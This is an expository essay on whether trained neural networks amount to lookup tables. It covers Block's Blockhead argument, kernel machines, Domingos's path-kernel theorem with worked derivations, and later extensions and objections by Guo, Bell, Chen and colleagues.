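# Are trained neural networks lookup tables? Formal results on kernel machines, associative memories and nearest-neighbor models

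## Lookup tables, kernel machines and trained networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers on example data until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones, and the tuned function then handles inputs that were not in the data. A lookup table instead stores an output for each input and retrieves it when given that input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, distinguishes retrieving an output from generating one, using the multiplication table as an example. A table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, but someone who knows how to multiply can work out that the answer is 156.

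Several formal results nevertheless describe a trained network as close to a lookup table. Some express its output as a weighted comparison of the input with every training example, and others as retrieval from a memory that completes partial patterns. Researchers have also built language models that search stored text for the nearest match. This work lends support to the lookup reading, the view that a trained network answers by consulting stored training examples and does not work anything out. A network's outputs alone cannot show whether this view is right because, as Yetman notes, a table can exactly reproduce any function with a finite number of inputs.

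### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block built an argument on that fact in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Block argued against the idea behind the test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever a questioner types. If that were true, any machine with that capacity would be intelligent. Block described a machine that has the capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

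Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. The number of strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour is enormous but finite, since English has finitely many words. A very large team of programmers keeps the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense. The machine stores these on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the hour. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead.

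Block wrote that his lookup-table machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. In a note, he added that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because "its information processing is of the most elementary sort". He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He allowed that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. But he admitted that he could not explain the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks, so his example is a clear case of an unintelligent machine but does not show how rich the processing must be for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts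 that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes.

The size of the tape matters when applying the example to real systems. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, supposed ("utterly arbitrarily", he wrote) that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred of these per hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings for one hour. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of a hundred words over a vocabulary of 10,000. Even far shorter exchanges would need a table too large to build. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of exactly twenty tokens.

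None of this troubled Block, who needed only a logically possible machine. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reports a calculation, based on the information capacity of space-time, that a physical memorizing machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds. No training text comes close to covering the possible sequences either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that the largest Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A text of that length contains at most 2 trillion different twenty-token stretches, fewer than one in 10⁸¹ of the possible ones. Nearly all the rest are gibberish, but even Block's 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences outnumber the stretches in the training text by about five hundred to one.

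### Similarity in place of exact match

A network that handles new sentences cannot be relying on an exact table alone, so if it works by lookup, it must also be able to retrieve approximate matches. In Yetman's translation example, an exact English–French table with entries for "cat" and "kitten" has none for "kitty". A looser system might index words by their adjacent letter pairs, find that "kitty" shares three of them with "kitten" (ki, it, tt), and return *chaton*. Kernel methods, a well-studied family of statistical techniques, express this kind of approximate matching mathematically.

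A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals a dot product in some feature space. This means each input can be turned into a list of numbers, its features, so that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the score. For instance, the kernel K(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′² corresponds to the features (x, x²). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which equals 1 when the two inputs are equal, 0.61 when they are one unit apart and 0.14 when they are two units apart.

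Kernel regression, which Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed in 1964, uses these scores to form a weighted average. It keeps the stored inputs xᵢ with their values yᵢ and predicts

f(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ),

so that stored points similar to the query count for more. A kernel machine has a slightly different form:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here each stored example has a fixed coefficient aᵢ, and b is a constant. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) explains that the designer usually picks the kernel by hand to suit the data, and an optimization algorithm then sets the coefficients.

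An example with three stored points illustrates both. The inputs are 1, 2 and 4, and their values are 10, 20 and 40, so each value is ten times its input. The task is to predict the value at x = 3 with the Gaussian kernel. The last column gives the coefficients that make a kernel machine with b = 0 reproduce all three stored values exactly.

| Stored input | Stored value | Similarity to x = 3 | Share in the average | Kernel-machine coefficient |
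|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.135 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.607 | 45% | 14.30 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.607 | 45% | 38.05 |

Kernel regression predicts 1 + 9 + 18 = 28. The kernel machine multiplies each coefficient by the similarity beside it and gets 0.12 + 8.68 + 23.08, or about 31.9. The rule "ten times the input" gives 30, so both methods are fairly accurate between the stored points.

At x = 10, where the rule gives 100, both methods fail. Kernel regression returns 40 because the point at 4 is still much nearer than the others and gets nearly all the weight. Whatever the weights, an average stays within the range of the stored values. The kernel machine returns almost exactly 0 because all three similarities are nearly 0, leaving only b.

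How far a kernel machine can go beyond its examples depends on the kernel, so the use of stored examples does not by itself cause this failure. If the Gaussian kernel is replaced with the plain product K(x, x′) = xx′ and the three points are given the coefficients 0, 0 and 2.5, the machine computes 2.5 × 4 × x = 10x, which fits the stored values and is correct at x = 10 and everywhere else.

### Training by gradient descent

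Training adjusts a network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its outputs. A modern network has millions or billions of them, spread over many layers of simple operations. A training example is an input paired with the output that the designers want for it. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how a slight change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples rather than the whole training set.

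The smallest network, f(x) = wx, has one weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the only training example is input 2 with output 20, and the loss is half the squared error. The first prediction is 0, the loss is 200, and the slope of the loss with respect to w is (0 − 20) × 2 = −40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the weight by 4, which makes the prediction 8 and the loss 72. The second step raises the weight to 6.4, and further steps bring it closer to 10, where the loss is zero.

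Language models are first trained on next-token prediction. Each position in a real text supplies an example, with the preceding text as the input and the token that actually came next as the target. Given "The cat is on the", the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the loss is high if the actual next token received a low probability. Millière and Buckner describe how the parameters begin as random numbers, so that the first predictions are no better than chance, and then change through small adjustments over billions of steps. The trained model generates text by adding one token and repeating the process with the longer text. Many models also go through further training, for instance on human rankings of their replies.

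The one-weight network also shows why someone might think a trained network works by comparing inputs with examples. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a training input to w. If the network is trained on the three points in the table, starting from w = 0 with a small enough learning rate, the final weight has the form w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, where each coefficient is the sum of the corrections caused by one example. Its output wx is therefore a₁x₁x + a₂x₂x + a₃x₃x, which is a kernel machine with the kernel xx′. The same function is also multiplication by 10, although the two descriptions sound like opposites. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a related formula for differentiable models of any architecture, in the limit of infinitely small steps.

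### The training set, the weights and the prompt

People who say that a network answers "from memory" may be referring to any of three stores, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them.

Once training is over, an ordinary network has no access to its training set, the examples it was trained on. In the one-weight case, someone could delete all three points and the network would still return 100 for an input of 10. Kernel regression would stop working after the deletion, because it uses the stored points for every prediction. Nearest-neighbor language models also rely on stored data, since they search a collection of text while they run.

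Training produces weights, which need not contain the examples in any recoverable form. The weight 10 could have come from the three points in the table or from the pairs "5, 50" and "7, 70", and nobody could tell which by inspecting it. Networks with billions of weights can store far more, and they do retain some text word for word. Millière and Buckner point to lawsuits against OpenAI, notably from the New York Times, that document long verbatim reproductions of copyrighted articles. Finding out how much the weights retain, and of which examples, requires measurement.

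The prompt is the text given to a model when it is used. Its contents can change what the model does, even though the weights stay fixed. For example, if a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by another English sentence, the model will usually translate that sentence into French. Researchers call this in-context learning. While running, a model has access to the examples in its prompt but not to its training examples.

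A finding about one store, such as the prompt, does not carry over to another, such as the weights. Attention is the operation by which a language model weighs the tokens of its prompt against each other, so a proof that attention works like memory retrieval directly concerns the tokens in the prompt. Domingos derived a formula that sums over the training set, but such a formula does not establish that the running network stores each example separately. He considered it an advantage that the network needs no separate copies. On his account, the weights are a superposition of the training examples, blended into one set of numbers, and the network matches a query against the whole blend at once.

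Domingos took his result to show that deep networks memorize their training data and compare new inputs with it, instead of discovering new representations as most researchers suppose they do. Others reply that such formulas omit the most important fact, which is that training changes the features a network uses to compare inputs. Still others consider the formulas true but trivial, since a description that fits every function gives no information about any particular one. Some philosophers and psychologists accept the description but don't see it as a criticism, because they consider comparing a new case with remembered ones a respectable way of thinking.

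## The case that gradient descent memorizes examples and compares

The best argument for the lookup reading is Domingos's theorem about models trained by gradient descent in very small steps. The trained model's answer to a new input x equals its answer before training plus one term for each training example. Each term is the example's similarity to x multiplied by the model's error on that example during training.

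### The theorem and its proof

The similarity in the theorem is between gradients, not inputs. The gradient of the output at x, written ∇f(x), has one number per weight: how fast the output at x changes as that weight increases. The tangent kernel of two inputs, Kₜ(x, x′), is the dot product of their gradients at time t in training. When it is large and positive, a small training step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. When it is zero, the step leaves the output at x almost unchanged.

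The proof begins by making the steps of gradient descent smaller and smaller. In the limit, the weights follow a smooth curve, known as gradient flow, and each weight moves at a speed equal to minus the slope of the loss:

dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ.

As the weights move, so does the output y at x. By the chain rule of calculus, the speed of y is the effect of each weight on y times the speed of that weight, added up over all the weights:

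dy/dt = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt) = −Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂L/∂wⱼ).

The loss is a sum over the training examples, and the weights affect it only through the outputs yᵢ on those examples. Applying the chain rule again therefore splits the slope of the loss into one part per example:

∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂yᵢ)(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ).

Let eᵢ stand for −∂L/∂yᵢ. If the loss is half the squared error, eᵢ is simply the wanted output minus the current one. Substituting this into the equation for dy/dt and changing the order of the two sums gives

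dy/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ) = Σᵢ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

because the inner sum is the dot product of the two gradients. At each moment, every example pushes the output at x by its own remaining error times its similarity to x. Adding up these pushes over the whole of training gives the trained model, where f₀ is the untrained one:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

To turn this into a kernel machine, Domingos defined the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which is the tangent kernel added up over the course of training. He then multiplied and divided each term by it:

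f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, with aᵢ = ∫ eᵢ Kₜ dt / ∫ Kₜ dt and b = f₀(x).

The coefficient aᵢ is the example's average error during training, weighted by the example's similarity to x at each moment. It therefore depends on x, unlike the coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine. The division used to compute this average does not change the prediction. Domingos noted that the proof works equally well if we move the errors into the kernel and set every coefficient to −1.

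These steps require only that the output and the loss be differentiable and that the loss be a sum over examples. They don't depend on what the layers compute, which is why Domingos could claim the result for "every model learned by gradient descent".

### A worked case

Take the one-weight network f(x) = wx, starting from w = 0, with half the squared error as the loss and two training examples, (1, 1) and (2, 2). The gradient of the output at x is just x, so the tangent kernel is xx′ throughout training. The errors on the two examples are 1 − w and 2 − 2w, and gradient flow gives

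dw/dt = (1 − w) × 1 + (2 − 2w) × 2 = 5(1 − w).

The solution is w = 1 − e⁻⁵ᵗ, which approaches 1 and reaches 0.99995 by t = 2, or after about 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. The table shows Domingos's formula for the query x = 3 at t = 2.

| Training example | Path kernel with x = 3 | Average error during training | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
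| (2, 2) | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The contributions add up to 3, the right answer. If training continued, the path kernel would keep growing and the average errors would shrink, but their products would stay at 0.6 and 2.4.

The query lies outside the range of the training inputs, which run from 1 to 2. The two examples contribute 0.2x and 0.8x for any x, so the prediction is also correct at x = 100, where they contribute 20 and 80. The kernel form does not prevent extrapolation here, just as it did not with the plain product kernel in the earlier three-point example.

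The path kernel is simple here because the tangent kernel never changes. The smallest network in which it does change has two layers with one weight each, f(x) = uvx. The gradient with respect to the weights is (vx, ux), so the tangent kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. If both weights start at 0.5 and the network trains on the single example (1, 1), they rise together to 1, and the kernel grows from 0.5xx′ to 2xx′. An error late in training therefore moves the output up to four times as much as an equal error at the start. The tangent kernel hardly changes in the lazy regime, but outside that regime the formula has to include the kernel's values from the whole of training.

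### What Domingos inferred

Domingos sees a network's weights as a superposition of the training examples, with each example appearing as its gradient. In the worked case, (1, 1) contributes 0.2 to the final weight and (2, 2) contributes 0.8, and the network computes 3 × 1 rather than 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8. Domingos used a similar illustration in *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, a 2020 interview with the Allen School, his university's computer science school. Instead of 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9, one can compute 3 × 21, and the 5, 7 and 9 are then "superposed" in the 21.

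Superposition would explain how a similarity-based method could handle so much data. Domingos pointed out that a million images of a million pixels each take up terabytes. An ordinary similarity-based method has to go through all of them for each new picture, and it may also need a table of the similarities between every pair of examples, which for a million examples has a trillion entries. A network keeps only its weights and processes the new picture once. However, the arithmetic analogy is exact only when the tangent kernel stays fixed. Otherwise, the formula compares x with the examples at every stage of training, whereas the finished network uses only its final weights.

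In the same interview, Domingos said that "all gradient descent does is memorize the training examples" and then compare new ones with them. He traced this kind of learning to the 1950s and said it was "a bit of a shock" to find that deep learning does nothing more. He expected some researchers to resist the conclusion, "but a theorem is a theorem". He said he wanted to understand deep learning better, not to attack it.

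In Domingos's account, networks compare how the function behaves at each input, not the raw inputs themselves. The maxima of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart, yet the path kernel can treat them as close because the function behaves the same way at each. The architecture also builds knowledge into the comparison. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, has a kernel suited to objects that can appear anywhere in the picture. Domingos considered this a major advantage over older kernel machines, whose designers could supply only general notions of similarity.

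Domingos also offered the theorem as an explanation of why networks are brittle. Their accuracy can fall quickly as inputs move away from the nearest training example, as can that of kernel estimators when the inputs have many dimensions. In the interview, he gave the example of a network that labels a car as an ostrich after a slight change to the picture. But the worked case shows that distance from the training examples does not have to cause errors, and a slightly changed picture is still very close to the original in its pixels. The explanation works only if the slight change to the picture greatly changes the gradient. His paper has no experiments, so it does not show that this happens.

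His most controversial inference was that deep networks do little representation learning, the discovery of useful features that nobody programmed in. He told his interviewer that there was "not much representation learning going on" in them. He argued that, like other kernel machines, these networks rely on predefined features, "namely the gradients of a predefined function", and that gradient descent only selects among these features. The theorem alone does not establish this. The architecture is fixed in advance, but the gradients depend on the weights, which change during training. Even in the network uvx, the features vx and ux are twice as large at the end of training as at the start.

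Domingos extended the theorem well beyond deep networks. Some learning problems are convex, which means the loss has no valleys where gradient descent could get stuck above the lowest point. When such a problem has a single best solution, he argued, that solution is a kernel machine however it was found, because gradient descent would have reached it too. In the worked case, someone who found the slope 1 by algebra would have the same model, with the same division into 0.6 and 2.4.

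### Random batches, momentum and adaptive steps

Domingos proved his theorem for infinitely small steps that each use every example, whereas real training takes finite steps on random batches. He suggested handling batches by counting an example's term only while it is in the current batch, and left further variants of gradient descent as an open problem.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem for four common training methods. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes each step using the gradient on a random batch of examples. Momentum carries part of each step into later ones. RMSprop takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have recently been large. Adam combines momentum with RMSprop's rescaling.

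Random batches make the final weights random, so the new theorems describe the expected output, averaged over all possible choices of batches. The proof for SGD replaces the separate steps with a continuous random process that moves down the slope of the loss, with added noise of the same size as the batch noise. An earlier result guarantees that averages computed from this process differ from those of real SGD by at most a constant times the learning rate η, at every step up to a fixed training time. Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, then splits the change in the output into Domingos's sum, a noise term whose average is zero, and a remainder proportional to η. The other training methods alter the sum.

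| Method | Change to the comparison with each example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Averaged over random training paths | At most proportional to η |
| Momentum | An example's earlier gradients also count, with a weight that decays over time | At most proportional to η |
| RMSprop | Weights with large recent gradients count for less in the dot product | At most proportional to η |
| Adam | Both changes | At most proportional to √η |

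The error bound is proportional to η for SGD and to √η for Adam, so cutting it to a tenth requires a learning rate ten times smaller for SGD and a hundred times smaller for Adam. The theorems for RMSprop and Adam also assume that the settings that control how long past gradients affect the updates approach 1 as the learning rate shrinks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, users keep Adam's momentum setting fixed, for example at 0.9.

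All four theorems require the network to be smooth. This excludes networks with the popular ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its graph has a corner at zero. The theorem for SGD still holds while the input to every ReLU unit stays on the same side of the corner, but training may cross the corners repeatedly, and Guo and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their image classifiers use ReLU, so the experiments on them illustrate the kernel picture, but the theorem does not strictly cover them.

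The same paper applies the SGD formula to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. The sum then runs over training images at every level of noise. Guo and colleagues argue that each stage draws mainly on training at nearby noise levels, because the network receives similar codes for similar levels and this makes the gradients similar, but none of their experiments measures this.

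### Corrections for steps of finite size

A single training step of the network uvx shows why finite steps make the kernel formula inexact. With both weights at 0.5 and the example (1, 1), the output at x = 1 is 0.25, the error is 0.75 and the tangent kernel is 0.5. For a learning rate of 0.1, the kernel formula predicts that the output will rise by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375. The step raises each weight to 0.5375, which makes the output 0.2889, a rise of 0.0389. The formula is 0.0014 too low because it leaves out the product of the two weight changes. Halving the learning rate cuts this shortfall per step to a quarter, but training then takes twice as many steps, so the kernel formula's total error falls by about half.

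Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, calculated the main part of this error. For gradient descent on the full training set, their formula is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt + (η/2) Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ Kₜᶜᵘʳ(x, xᵢ) dt,

with a remaining error proportional to η². The new quantity is Kₜᶜᵘʳ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ H ∇f(x′), where H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slope of the loss changes in each direction. It compares the same two gradients as before but gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. Where the loss curves downward, it can even give a point negative similarity to itself, so it is a correction to a kernel and not always a kernel in its own right.

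SGD adds another term, which depends on how the output at x curves as the weights change and on how much the gradients vary between batches. Smaller batches make it larger. In the lecture slides *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, Morel (2026) counts this term among the "interpolation corrections" that preserve the formula's structure. The term does come from the training examples, since their differences cause the batch noise, but it does not multiply an example's error by its similarity to x. With this term included, the output of SGD is not purely a sum of comparisons in Domingos's sense.

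Guo and colleagues checked the formulas on a small network trained on 20 points of a wavy curve between −2 and 2. For full gradient descent, they subtracted the path-kernel term from the change in the network's output and found that the remainder shrank in proportion to the learning rate. When they also subtracted the curvature term, the remainder shrank in proportion to the square of the learning rate. The same pattern held outside the training range, at inputs between 2.5 and 3 and at −3.5, though with larger errors. This confirms that the formula correctly describes the network's output at those inputs, whether or not that output is right. The results for SGD followed the predicted pattern more loosely and varied visibly between runs.

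A single run can differ from the average that the formulas describe. Guo and colleagues proved an upper bound on this difference that shrinks with √η and with larger batches but grows exponentially with training time, so it can be very loose for long runs. In a test with 800 training points and 20 runs per batch size, the outputs varied most between runs with batches of 4. They hardly varied with batches of 800, because every step then uses the whole training set and there is no batch noise.

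### Digits and letters outside the training data

In the earlier of the two papers, Guo and colleagues also examined how the tangent kernel changes during training. In one task, points on a circle belong to one class and points in a disk inside it to the other. The researchers chose several points and found the 100 training points most similar to each. These neighbors were a mixture of both classes when similarity was measured by ordinary distance, but with the tangent kernel, more of them shared the chosen point's class as training went on, until most did. Tests with handwritten digits and small color photographs gave a similar result. The kernel mixed the classes before training, but afterward images were similar under the kernel to others of their class and nearly unrelated to the rest.

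These results count against Domingos's doubts about representation learning, because a network that compares inputs by a measure it learned in training has learned something about which differences matter. Domingos says that gradient descent selects features from a space set by the architecture. That is consistent with the results only if "selecting" can include thoroughly changing which inputs the network treats as similar.

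Guo and colleagues then tested inputs unlike the training data. They trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST dataset and plotted the gradients for all ten digits in two dimensions, with similar gradients placed close together. The five trained digits formed separate clusters, but the digits 5 to 9 did not. They call this a sign of "extrapolation failure". It shows that the learned similarity is specific to the training task, but training did not require the network to separate digits that were missing from both its data and its labels.

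Their test with printed digits is fairer, because the correct labels were available to the network. It was trained on handwritten examples of all ten digits, then classified ten printed images of each. Guo and colleagues describe its performance on unfamiliar inputs as poor, yet its training partly transferred to the new style. The full results in Morel's slides show 77 correct answers out of 100, where guessing would give about 10. The network got six out of ten right for each of the digits 6, 7 and 9, and at least eight out of ten for each of the others. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits' gradients were more similar to those of the handwritten ones, as the kernel view predicts.

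For the letters M, N, U, V and A, the tangent kernel showed low similarity to every digit. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network "primarily memorizes and interpolates within the training distribution". But no digit is the right label for an M, so a good digit classifier should produce low similarity to all of them.

Their clearest example of failed extrapolation is a network with six ReLU units that learned the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit is inactive below a threshold. When all six thresholds started at 1, every unit took part in training and the error on test inputs fell steadily. When one threshold started at 2, that unit was inactive on every training input, so its weights never changed. For inputs above 2, it added an untrained contribution to the output, and the test error stayed higher. In kernel terms, the gradient at such an input has nonzero entries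 where every training gradient has zeros, so no training example can correct that unit's contribution. Both networks had the same architecture and training data, and both fit Domingos's description, so the description alone does not determine how well a network extrapolates.

A more general theorem in the paper shows that, under squared error, the error that remains once training has settled lies almost entirely in directions that the kernel cannot reach. The proof measures the training loss over the whole distribution of possible inputs, so it does not address how a network generalizes from a limited set of examples, although Guo and colleagues present the theorem as a result about generalization.

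Based on the theorems and experiments, they describe learning as memory. In their account, training stores information about the examples in the geometry of the gradients, and predictions come from "kernel-weighted retrieval and aggregation of these stored features". How well a network generalizes then depends on how well a new input aligns with this "feature memory". Morel explains it more simply in slides, writing that networks "store residuals along the parameter path" and retrieve them to make predictions, where a residual is the error on one example at one moment of training. Computing the retrieval in the formula requires the training examples and the weights from every stage of training, and the finished network keeps neither.

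## Objections to calling a trained network a kernel machine

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition of a kernel machine, in which the coefficients aᵢ do not depend on the input, b is a constant, and K is a kernel. Domingos's formula meets only the last condition. The path kernel is a dot product added up over time, and *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) proves that this sum is a kernel. But the coefficients and b vary with the input x, as Domingos acknowledged in a remark on the theorem.

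The proven limits on a kernel machine's error on new data assume that these conditions hold. The comparison with lookup is also weaker without them. If an example's coefficient is fixed, the machine can store it with the example and use the same pair for every query, but if the coefficient depends on the query, the machine has to compute a new one each time.

### Coefficients that change with the query

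Suppose training lasts two units of time, and the model's error on one training example is 10 during the first unit and 2 during the second. Two queries, A and B, have the same total similarity to that example, but A is more similar to it during the first unit and B is more similar during the second.

| Query | Similarity, first unit | Similarity, second unit | Path kernel | Coefficient | Contribution |
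|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

In a kernel machine, an example contributes equally to two queries that are equally similar to it. Here the example contributes twice as much to query A as to query B, because A was similar to it when the network's error on that example was still large. The path kernel sums the similarities over training without regard to their timing, so the coefficient has to account for the timing and therefore differs between A and B.

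Courtois and colleagues find this dependence on x difficult to interpret. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* that such a model can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. If the coefficients could vary freely with x, the formula would fit any function. Domingos's coefficients are more restricted, because x affects the learned part of the output only through its tangent kernels with the training examples. *The Quantum Path Kernel* treats it as an open question whether such models form a wider class than kernel machines.

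Courtois and colleagues observe that, at any one moment in training, the rate at which the network's output changes is exactly a kernel machine, because the errors on the training examples are the same for every query. The difficulty comes from adding up these changes over training.

Domingos's alternative version moves the errors into K and gives every example the same coefficient. The formula then scores A and B differently, as it should, but K is no longer symmetric and so is not a kernel. It includes the model's error on the training example but has no matching factor for the query, because the query has no known right answer.

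Chen and colleagues proved a related theorem for training with a penalty on large weights in the last layer. They assume that the derivative of the loss on each example never changes sign, so the example always pushes the model's output on it in the same direction. This holds for two common classification losses, the hinge and logistic losses, but can fail for squared error. For example, if the one-weight network f(x) = wx starts at w = 0 and trains on (1, 1) and (2, 1), it settles at w = 0.6. The error on the second example starts at 1 and ends at −0.2, so that example first pushes the output up and later down.

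When the sign of the loss derivative is constant, each coefficient is 1 or −1, according to the example's label. The penalty also multiplies b, the untrained model's output, by e^(−λT), where λ is the penalty's strength and T is the training time, so less than 1% of b remains when λT = 5. But the kernel now includes the size of the loss derivative, which makes it asymmetric again. Chen and colleagues concede that their kernel is valid only while that size is constant, as it can be early in training with the hinge loss. Bell and colleagues later raised the same objection to the theorem.

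### An exact formula for finite steps

Domingos and Chen et al. both assumed infinitely small training steps. Courtois et al. replaced the integral over training with a sum over the actual steps and found that the remaining error is at most a constant times the sum of the squared learning rates. One of their experiments used 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so that sum was 1. Since the constant is unknown, the theorem does not guarantee that the error in such a run is small.

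Bell and colleagues removed the error altogether. During one step of gradient descent, the weights jump from one set of values to the next. The change in the output at x equals the dot product of that jump with the gradient at x, averaged along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The jump itself is a sum of training gradients, all taken at the start of the step. This gives

change in f(x) = η Σᵢ eᵢ ḡ(x) · g(xᵢ),

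where ḡ(x) is the average gradient at the query and g(xᵢ) is the starting gradient at the training example. The formula is exact for steps of any size.

In the earlier one-step example with the network uvx, both weights rose from 0.5 to 0.5375, and the kernel formula slightly underestimated the rise in the output. The exact formula uses the query's average gradient, (0.51875, 0.51875), and the example's starting gradient, (0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.51875. Multiplying this by the learning rate of 0.1 and the error of 0.75 gives the true rise, 0.0389.

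In this calculation, the query and the training example are the same input, x = 1, yet they have different gradients. This would make the similarity asymmetric, so Bell and colleagues tag every input as a training point or a test point. A training picture and an identical query picture then count as different inputs with different features. The tags restore symmetry, and K is a true kernel on the tagged inputs. However, the similarity between two pictures now depends on their tags as well as their content, and Bell and colleagues note that the features need not be continuous.

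Keeping b constant requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input. In practice, setting all the weights in the last layer to zero before training achieves this, so a classifier starts by giving every class the same probability.

Even then, the errors eᵢ change from step to step, so each step has its own coefficients. In general, the exact formula therefore describes an ensemble that sums one kernel machine per step. A run of 10,000 steps yields 10,000 kernel machines, each with its own kernel.

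Bell and colleagues combine the kernel machines into one by treating part of the loss calculation as part of the network. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to the raw scores shrinks as the network improves, but its derivative with respect to the log-probabilities is always −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Treating the log-probabilities as the network's output therefore makes the coefficients constant, so a single kernel machine reproduces the classifier.

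The gradients still contain the changing errors. For a model with two classes and one raw score, the gradient of the logarithm of the correct class's probability p is 1 − p times the gradient of the score. This factor is 0.5 for an example at p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one at p = 0.99. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' version, the same rescaling applies to the query, so the kernel stays symmetric. But the similarity between two inputs now depends on the model's confidence about each of them.

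Bell and colleagues point out that this method does not work for squared error, and they leave open which other losses allow a single kernel. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) later develops a more general version of the formula that does not reduce to a single kernel. Bell acknowledges that the generalized function is not strictly a kernel.

Numerical tests support the exact formula. Bell and colleagues trained a small network on three clusters of points in 100 dimensions, and their kernel machine matched its outputs to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, the kernel machine's predictions did not match the network's accurately when they approximated the average gradient with a single value per step, as the older formulas do. Averaging over 200 points within each step gave a close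 match, so the size of real training steps affects how well the older approximation works.

The kernel in the first test was not much like a Gaussian one. Its values did not follow the distance between points, and in most directions the kernel machine became more confident farther from the training data. Some points near the boundaries between classes counted for more than the rest of their class. Bell and colleagues suggest that the network was still getting these points wrong late in training. They conclude that most of an example's contribution reflects an overall change in the network's internal representation. That conclusion goes beyond what two small tests can show, but it fits poorly with the idea that the network retrieves a few similar examples for each query.

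How an answer is divided among the training examples is also partly a matter of choice. Bell and colleagues note that the straight line is not the only valid path between two sets of weights. Changing the weights one at a time instead gives a different average gradient at the query, and therefore a different kernel. The final output is the same, but the contribution assigned to each training example can change.

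### A kernel that training has to supply

A kernel machine usually has a kernel chosen in advance and coefficients set by learning, but the single-kernel version of Bell and colleagues' formula reverses this. The labels determine the coefficients before training starts, so everything the network learns has to appear in the kernel. Bell and colleagues themselves write that the kernel represents nearly all of the information the network uses.

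To calculate this kernel for their MNIST test, Bell and colleagues reloaded the network from each training step and computed a gradient for every training image. Because the calculation needs these saved networks, it can help explain a trained network's predictions but cannot replace training. The usual guarantees for kernels chosen in advance also do not automatically apply to this one, because it depends on the same training data.

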